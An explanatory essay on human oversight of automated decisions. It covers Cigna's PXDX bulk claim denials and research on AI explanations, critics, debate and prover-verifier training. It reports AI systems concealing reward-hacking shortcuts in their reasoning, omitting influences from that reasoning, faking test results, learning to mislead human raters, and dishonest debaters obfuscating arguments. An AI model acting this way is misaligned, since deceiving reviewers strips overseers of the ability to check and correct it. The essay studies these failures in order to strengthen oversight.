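Many US states require an insurance company's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to check whether the tests and treatments in each claim were on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When they were not, doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

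PXDX was a simple matching program that Cigna had used for over a decade, so the case is weak evidence of how doctors respond to modern AI. But it illustrates how a company can reduce a legal duty of review to a signature.

Doing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At four minutes each, it would take 20,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, reported that four minutes was Cigna's target in early 2022 for a different job, deciding whether to approve expensive care in advance. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that they could not do that job well in that time.

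The cost of a real review had indirectly protected patients. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the creation of PXDX, told ProPublica that it had cost Cigna less to pay cheaper claims than to review them. Once doctors could deny claims in bulk, rejecting small claims became worthwhile. Before adding one nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

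Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. Patients could still face a bill, however. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the program's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members had sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company failed to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" reviews the state requires.

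### Blame without control

One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, and denial letters carried the signature of the doctor responsible. A patient would naturally blame the doctor who signed, although Cigna had designed the process and sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of a system the operator could barely control. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because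 they misread a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They still received much of the blame for the accident.

Cigna's doctors fit this description less well, because they knew they were signing denials without opening the files. They could have objected, though perhaps at some risk to their jobs. Whether it is fair to blame an overseer depends on whether they had enough information, authority and time to act differently. Articles 14 and 26 cover information and authority but set no minimum review time. An overseer who receives 400 automated rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The Act does not specify whether the duty to give overseers "the necessary support" includes giving them more time, though a regulator might decide that it does.

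### What the laws can do when understanding is partial

These laws can still help people when nobody fully understands the output. Article 86 makes the deployer responsible for the explanation, so someone who is refused a loan can ask the bank for one without first working out which company built the model. This also makes it harder for the bank to blame its supplier. Crootof and her colleagues point out that a person in the loop can have jobs other than catching errors, such as justifying a decision or answering for it.

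An appeal can correct a decision even if the person who made it understood nothing about it. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, received a $350 bill after Cigna rejected a vitamin D test as medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The independent doctor could judge the case without understanding PXDX. But the appeal took months, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal such denials. At that rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would never be reviewed again.

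Documentation helps in a different way, by showing where software hasn't been tested. For example, a hospital may read that a company's trials included nobody over 75 and decide not to use the software for older patients. The hospital does this work once, however many recommendations the software makes. Regulators can't see whether a doctor understood a claim, but they can also use records to find reviews that were too short to be real, such as one that lasted 1.2 seconds.

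There is little direct evidence on whether oversight duties change outcomes. Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply, so nobody can measure their effect on wrongful rejections or other harm. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on AI in public benefits by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, draws on a workshop with advocates, officials and technical experts. Their experience is useful but cannot isolate the effect of a legal duty. The closest evidence comes from the experiments by Skitka and by Beck and colleagues, in which neither an instruction to verify nor a requirement to correct errors reduced the number people missed. But neither experiment put participants under a legal duty or put a professional licence at risk. A government could test a duty more directly by introducing it in some offices before others and comparing how many wrong decisions each later has to reverse.

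## Do explanations written by the AI help people catch its errors?

People who don't have time to work through an AI's output themselves can ask the AI to explain it. Some rules already rely on such explanations. Ghostty suggests that contributors question an agent about the codebase, and the FDA expects some medical software to show doctors the basis for its recommendations. An AI can write an explanation in seconds, so if its explanations helped people catch its errors, people could meet a requirement to understand AI-generated work even with much more output.

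An explanation can help someone find a mistake even if it doesn't truthfully describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, a driver can check that the roads on a suggested route connect without knowing how the software found it. A truthful explanation can also be unhelpful. If an AI truthfully reported that its code copied a common pattern from its training data, a reviewer still wouldn't know whether the code worked.

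### More agreement, right or wrong

Explanations seemed to improve people's decisions in early experiments, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anyone who simply trusted it more would have improved. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87%.

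Bansal and colleagues therefore used tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could highlight the words that counted most towards the answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared short arguments, including some for wrong answers.

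On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw its explanation reached 88%, which was not a reliable difference. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes without help.

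### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations did help. Across five studies, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted route to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, which they called overreliance.

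The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Checking the route took about as much work as solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one. The researchers also wrote the route out as a list of directions, such as left, up and right. This gave people the same information, but they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

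People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. Beck and colleagues' bonus may have failed because a little extra care was unlikely to lift a worker into the top tenth.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) offer a general theory that fits these results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of mathematical problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network with 20 points and 40 links has about 3.5 billion possible colourings (3²⁰), but a person can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

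Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the last three they did, but people might have done as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they presumably knew how each experiment had turned out.

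The maze experiments also made errors unusually easy to find, because the route shown with every wrong suggestion passed through a wall. But a language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible flaw.

### Newer experiments with language models

Explanations from language models have helped people in at least one experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports how people answered LSAT questions with four kinds of help:

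| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Its answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both results, whereas Bansal and colleagues had found a trade-off on the same kind of question. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people can check each step of an argument against the text. A language model's explanation may also contain more steps to check than the one- or two-sentence explanations in the earlier experiment.

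Even with this help, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. At the rates in the last row, people would do better than the AI alone only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time. With a more accurate AI, they would score higher by accepting every answer.

The results were worse when people had no way to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated that situation and tested three kinds of explanation: the reasoning a model writes before it answers, a summary of that reasoning, and an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning and the later explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong. Only a two-sided "dual explanation" made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But when Bansal and colleagues had earlier shown people evidence for a second answer, overall accuracy did not reliably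 improve, so it is not yet clear how much two-sided explanations help.

Explanations have not clearly helped programmers either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-generated assertions (statements in a program of what should be true when it runs) were correct and complete. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor ones lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% and made the programmers more confident.

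A smaller experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), measured programmers' trust instead of their accuracy. Its 34 participants trusted an AI code reviewer more when it gave fuller explanations. Yet those who saw the fullest explanations also rejected more of its recommendations. They may have used the extra detail to disagree, but the experiment was not designed to test whether they rejected the right recommendations.

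An explanation can also mislead by leaving out doubts. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models business data that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models gave suitable warnings in at least 91.7% of responses when asked to assess the evidence as academics would, but in only one of 200 when asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the warnings back in at least 71.4% of cases. A reviewer who asks an agent to justify its change may therefore hear fewer doubts than one who asks what could be wrong with it.

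A project could ask a second AI to read the explanation, but AI reviewers can also rely on it too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code that came with notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. False notes that a safety check was present reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing did little harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note separately, then showing it which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

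### Is the explanation a true account?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether this text is a record of how they reached the answer. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, some of which suggested that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint's influence.

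The least open model acknowledged it 39.7% of the time and the most open 89.9%. A keyword search suggested that models acknowledged it much less often in their final answers (about 28.6%) than in their reasoning (about 87.5%). This matters for code review because a reviewer may see only the agent's final summary. The exact rates are uncertain, since different methods of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

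Planted hints are artificial, but something similar could easily happen in software. Suppose a bug report blames the wrong function. An agent might accept this diagnosis, change that function and present the diagnosis as its own finding. The reviewer would think two independent investigations had agreed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning even without planted hints. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had the problem.

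Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less truthful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google mistakenly penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Google did not use the run for any released model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone relying on the model's own words would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number left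 unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic made the same mistake several times, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning).

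A software project could create a similar incentive. If maintainers rejected every change whose log showed a shortcut, contributors would have a reason to delete that entry or tell their agents not to write it. The logs are still useful for investigating a fault, but a log that shows no shortcuts is weak evidence that the agent took none.

### One small change, explained in four ways

Imagine a shop that offers free delivery on orders that come to $50 or more after any voucher. Its program has a bug: customers whose orders come to exactly $50 still pay. An agent replaces the first line below with the second:

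```
free_delivery = (total - voucher) > 50
free_delivery = total >= 50
```

The new line fixes the bug but ignores vouchers. A customer who orders $55 of goods with a $10 voucher spends $45 and should pay for delivery, but now gets it free. The agent could offer a reviewer any of these explanations:

| Explanation | How the reviewer can check it | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A summary: "Orders of exactly $50 now get free delivery. Nothing else changes." | Read the code | Nothing reliable until they have read the code |
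| A test with a $50 order and no voucher | Run it on the old code, where it fails, and on the new code, where it passes | The agent fixed the reported bug |
| A trace, or list of the program's values at each step, for a $55 order with a $10 voucher | Compare the values with the shop's rule | The program compares $55 with the threshold, not $45 |
| A counterexample to the summary: the same order now gets free delivery | Run it on both versions | The summary's second sentence is false |

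The summary is the easiest of the four to read, but it saves the reviewer work only if they trust it. It may also discourage further checks, because a fluent summary makes it easy to check what the AI did and gives the reviewer no reason to ask whether the results make sense. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts, who started by checking what the AI had done and asked whether the results made sense only once something looked wrong.

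The test is better evidence, but only about the case it covers. An agent acting to get its change accepted would also be unlikely to provide the trace or the counterexample unprompted. Instead, the reviewer can choose which order to trace, or an automated check can look for counterexamples by running both versions on 10,000 random orders and listing those where the delivery charge differs. From that list, the reviewer could quickly see that the change affects orders with vouchers.

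This depends on the reviewer knowing the shop's rule. An agent that misunderstood the rule could write a test that expects free delivery on the $55 order, and the faulty code would pass. The reviewer would have to notice that the expected result was wrong. That should be easier than finding the fault in a long program, but the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study often misjudged statements of this kind.

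The reviewer also needs to see the test run, because an agent can report made-up results. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes an incident involving the coding service Replit in which an AI faked test results and the developer kept trusting it.

### What a rule could ask for

A project could require evidence that fits the contributor's claim. For a bug fix, this would be a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, with both runs done on the project's own servers. For a change that shouldn't affect behaviour, it would be a comparison of the old and new versions on many inputs. If an agent justifies a change by claiming that another part of the program already checks for bad data, the contributor should point to the exact line that does the check. Liu and Gao's results suggest that this kind of reassurance deserves the most suspicion.

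The agent can prepare most of this evidence, so the rule would add little work for contributors. How much work it saves reviewers depends on how the project presents the evidence. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' study, written directions gave the same route as the highlighted path but did not help people catch the AI's errors. Similarly, a reviewer who receives 400 lines of program values will probably not read them. A trace of one relevant order, with the wrong value beside the expected one, would be much more useful.

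Contributors could still include a summary to help reviewers navigate a change, but it should not count as evidence that the change is correct. A rule also should not treat the agent's written reasoning as proof of why it made a choice. Explanations may be more useful for helping contributors understand the code themselves, as they seemed to be for the two people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked the AI how its code worked.

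Maintainers have no quick way to check some of the things they need to judge, such as whether a feature is worth having. A project could ask the agent for the best arguments for and against its own design, or have another model criticise the design, but the reviewer would still have to decide which argument was right.

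## Can people judge work they cannot fully follow?

People can often judge work they could not have produced. A beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end. Scalable oversight is research on methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided. These methods rely on work being easier to judge than to produce, and are meant to make judging easier still with help from AI.

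*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how far help from AI might extend a person's ability to judge work. A person may recognise a good answer without being able to write one. They may also recognise a flaw they would have missed once an AI model points it out. If that model is wrong about the flaw, a second model can explain why. This is attractive for a comprehension gate because a reviewer would have to understand only the point in dispute instead of the whole change.

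### An AI that looks for faults

The simplest method is to have an AI criticise the work. A person may need only a minute to confirm a bug the AI has described, even if finding it in a long program could take hours. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise short summaries of texts, then asked people to list the summaries' flaws. People who saw the AI's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that human writers had made misleading on purpose.

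McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They needed known bugs to grade critiques against, so they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written code and describe each one. They then trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that people rated highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the AI's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, and many companies already run AI reviewers on their code changes.

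CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and false claims. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, but still more than reviewers working without AI.

In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that it was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Without a critique, second raters rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The critic was clearly useful, but only about one in four of its reports led to a serious problem.

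A project could require authors to run a critic on every change and respond to each point before asking for review. The reviewer would then check specific claims, such as "this function ignores refunds", which they could test by entering a refund. They would still need to know how the program should treat refunds, and they would have to do the checking, which even experts sometimes skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist repeatedly noted that they had checked the AI's claims about a paper's code by asking Claude Code, and admitted for another claim that they had not gone through the code by hand.

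A reviewer learns less from a critic that finds nothing. Saunders and colleagues found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed but not say what the flaw was, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. McAleese and colleagues tested their critic on bugs in short pieces of code, not on bugs spread across many lines or several files, which are often the hardest for a person to find too.

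### Debate, and how to halve an argument

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where the critique is itself hard to judge. Two AI models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both models to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

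When one of the two models makes a claim with several parts, the other picks the part it rates weakest, and the argument continues only on that part. The models therefore don't have to cover everything relevant to the question, and the person follows one short chain of points out of a very large number of possible chains.

Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates a shop's cash balance from 1,024 transactions, and the final figure is wrong because the program skipped a refund. Checking every transaction at a minute each would take a person about 17 hours. In a debate, the model defending the program, the proposer, states what the balance was halfway through. The opponent then says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the disputed half:

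| Round | Transactions in dispute | Proposer gives the balance after | Opponent says the mistake is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | 1–512 |
| 2 | 1–512 | 256 | 257–512 |
| 3 | 257–512 | 384 | 385–512 |
| 4 | 385–512 | 448 | 385–448 |
| 5 | 385–448 | 416 | 385–416 |
| 6 | 385–416 | 400 | 385–400 |
| 7 | 385–400 | 392 | 385–392 |
| 8 | 385–392 | 388 | 389–392 |
| 9 | 389–392 | 390 | 389–390 |
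| 10 | 389–390 | 389 | 389 |

After ten rounds, the dispute is down to a single transaction. Both models' answers list the balance before it as $12,310, and the proposer's answer lists the same balance afterwards. The judge looks up transaction 389, sees a refund of $40, and calculates that the balance should have fallen to $12,270, so the opponent wins. Doubling the number of transactions adds only one round, so an argument with a million steps would take 20 rounds.

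The proposer must not be able to change its earlier figures, or it could move the mistake each time the opponent got close. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues with images of handwritten digits showed how much this matters. Two programs, one honest and one lying, argued about which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a third program, the judge. The judge was right about 59% of the time when the pixels were random and about 89% of the time in debates where the liar had to name its digit in advance. That fell to about 74% when the liar could adapt its story.

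The same authors use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how much a debate could settle in principle. Let H be a judge who can answer simple questions quickly. Alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) gives the answer. With one AI, the judge can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which means that there is some answer x that the judge can confirm. With an opponent, this becomes

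∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that there is an answer x that survives every possible objection y. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in the class called PSPACE. This covers everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an impractically long time. Real models are not perfect players, and Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy.

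Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about a pull request might go. The opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The opponent objects to one step, a call to an outside library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A person can settle the dispute by checking the version, without reading the pull request.

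This would save a reviewer a lot of time, but it would not satisfy a rule like Ghostty's, because nobody would have to understand the code. The reviewer would learn that the library version was wrong but almost nothing about how the rest of the change works. If the team merged hundreds of changes this way, its comprehension debt would grow even if every verdict was right. When the opponent loses, the reviewer knows only that one objection failed. The reviewer can infer that the rest of the change is sound only if the opponent was good enough to find the weakest point.

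### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest proposer can exploit this by breaking an argument into parts so that one must be false but nobody can tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

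Suppose the proposer claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. Both models can determine that at least one of these claims is false, but the opponent has to guess which interval to dispute. The proposer then splits the chosen interval into ten more. If only one claim is false at each level, the opponent has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing right three times in a row, so the proposer will almost certainly win even though both models can determine that the number is not prime.

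Software could have similar problems. If a program rounds each of 1,024 transactions wrongly by half a cent, the final balance could be off by more than $5. A debate would end at one transaction, and a judge who thought half a cent was close enough would accept it.

One early answer was to make the proposer write out the whole argument in advance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), an honest model can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. But the 2025 paper points out that for a pull request, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of code works. The judge would still read only the disputed part, but focusing on one part would no longer save the models much work.

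In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 alternative, the opponent no longer has to find the false part. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a person judges the last one. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover chose the right direction.

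In the example of the ten intervals, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while giving no chance that all ten are true. The second estimate defeats the prover's argument. To earn anything, the prover has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong, but it can't tell which claim is false either. Whichever claim it picks is probably true, in which case the estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If the prover uses the same trick at the next level, the estimate will be off by about one point, and the prover will earn almost nothing.

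Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win and that an estimator can hold its own against a dishonest one with only moderately more computing power. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The prover must be able to answer correctly every question that could come up when it breaks down its argument.
- The person must judge the last, smallest question correctly.
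- The argument must be stable, so that a little doubt about each part does not create a lot of doubt about the conclusion.

An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. In this example ρ is 4, so if each study had a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most a 20% chance of changing. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could mean a 50% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

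A prover whose argument is honest but unstable loses, so the method rejects some good work to keep out bad work. For a pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover would need enough reliable tests that the case did not depend on any one of them. Careful reviewers already ask for something similar. The method also needs more computing as arguments branch more widely. The bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts at each level. That factor is 64 with two parts and about a billion with ten.

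Breaking up a question may also leave parts that are no easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that debate and similar methods assume one person can judge each part correctly, although experts may disagree about some parts. A debate could reduce "should we merge this?" to "will this feature be worth maintaining for five years?", and two experienced maintainers might still give different answers. Researchers do not yet know how often the parts of a difficult research question are easier to judge than the whole.

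### How well people judge debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The AI debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters could support theirs with quotations that software checked against the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

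| Share of correct verdicts | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince. AI judges reached the correct verdict more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a single adviser was. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary of a change also has a single adviser, so this result suggests that an agent that writes more persuasively could make the reviewer's judgments less accurate.

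The judges in this experiment lacked information, whereas a code reviewer can see all the code but may not be able to follow it. A checked quotation can make up for missing information, but it may not help someone who doesn't understand the passage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied judges in a position closer to the reviewer's. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

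The experiments involved 507 people. Among those who judged a debate alone, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among those with a single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a reliable change. Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people dropping a false belief and then guessing. The adviser group started slightly above 50%, so it could not have gained in this way.

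Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers gave confident judges' votes more weight, groups went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. A project that wants two or three people to judge a debate should therefore probably record their verdicts before they confer.

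Confident verdicts were also more often correct. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those from people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A project could accept only the confident verdicts and send the other changes to a specialist. In this experiment, the specialist would have received almost three-quarters of all cases, and a quarter of the confident verdicts would still have been wrong.

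Skilful rhetoric can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some versions used jargon or logical fallacies, some were longer, and some were designed to make an early impression stick. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

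The experiment may exaggerate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's arguments unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked what jargon meant, as an opponent in a real debate should. Such challenges would help only if judges listened to them, and Irving and colleagues had worried from the start that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. They suggested using several judges or training people to judge better.

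### What happens when AI learns to win approval

AI critics, debaters and coding agents may all learn from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that score well. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can score better by making wrong answers more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this had happened. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose sharply:

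| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the programs had become harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The researchers had rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because people checking code tended to write simple ones.

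In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the result. They found major bugs in the training code, which they say made the set-up unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people, but better evidence that people can miss faults in code that is hard to read and passes simple tests, whatever made it that way.

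A company could accidentally create the same incentive if it trained an agent on which changes its reviewers approved. The agent would learn what gets past them and what they usually test. Wen and colleagues found much less of the problem when they rewarded models for being correct. The company could come closer to rewarding correctness by also counting faults discovered later, though these might take months to appear.

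Debate might make this kind of training safer, because an opponent has a reason to expose a misleading answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, and the first responds before an AI judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues' review, models trained this way exploited flaws in the reward less often than models given standard training on AI feedback. But they also cite work in which debaters trained to win learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

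### Writing for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

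The researchers then used a large model to write solutions and a much smaller one to check them:

1. They trained the small model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the large model in two roles. In its helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the small model accepted. In its sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the small model accepted.
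3. They added the new solutions to the small model's training examples and started again.

Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge. By the end, people could judge these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, even though the model now solved far more of the same problems. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

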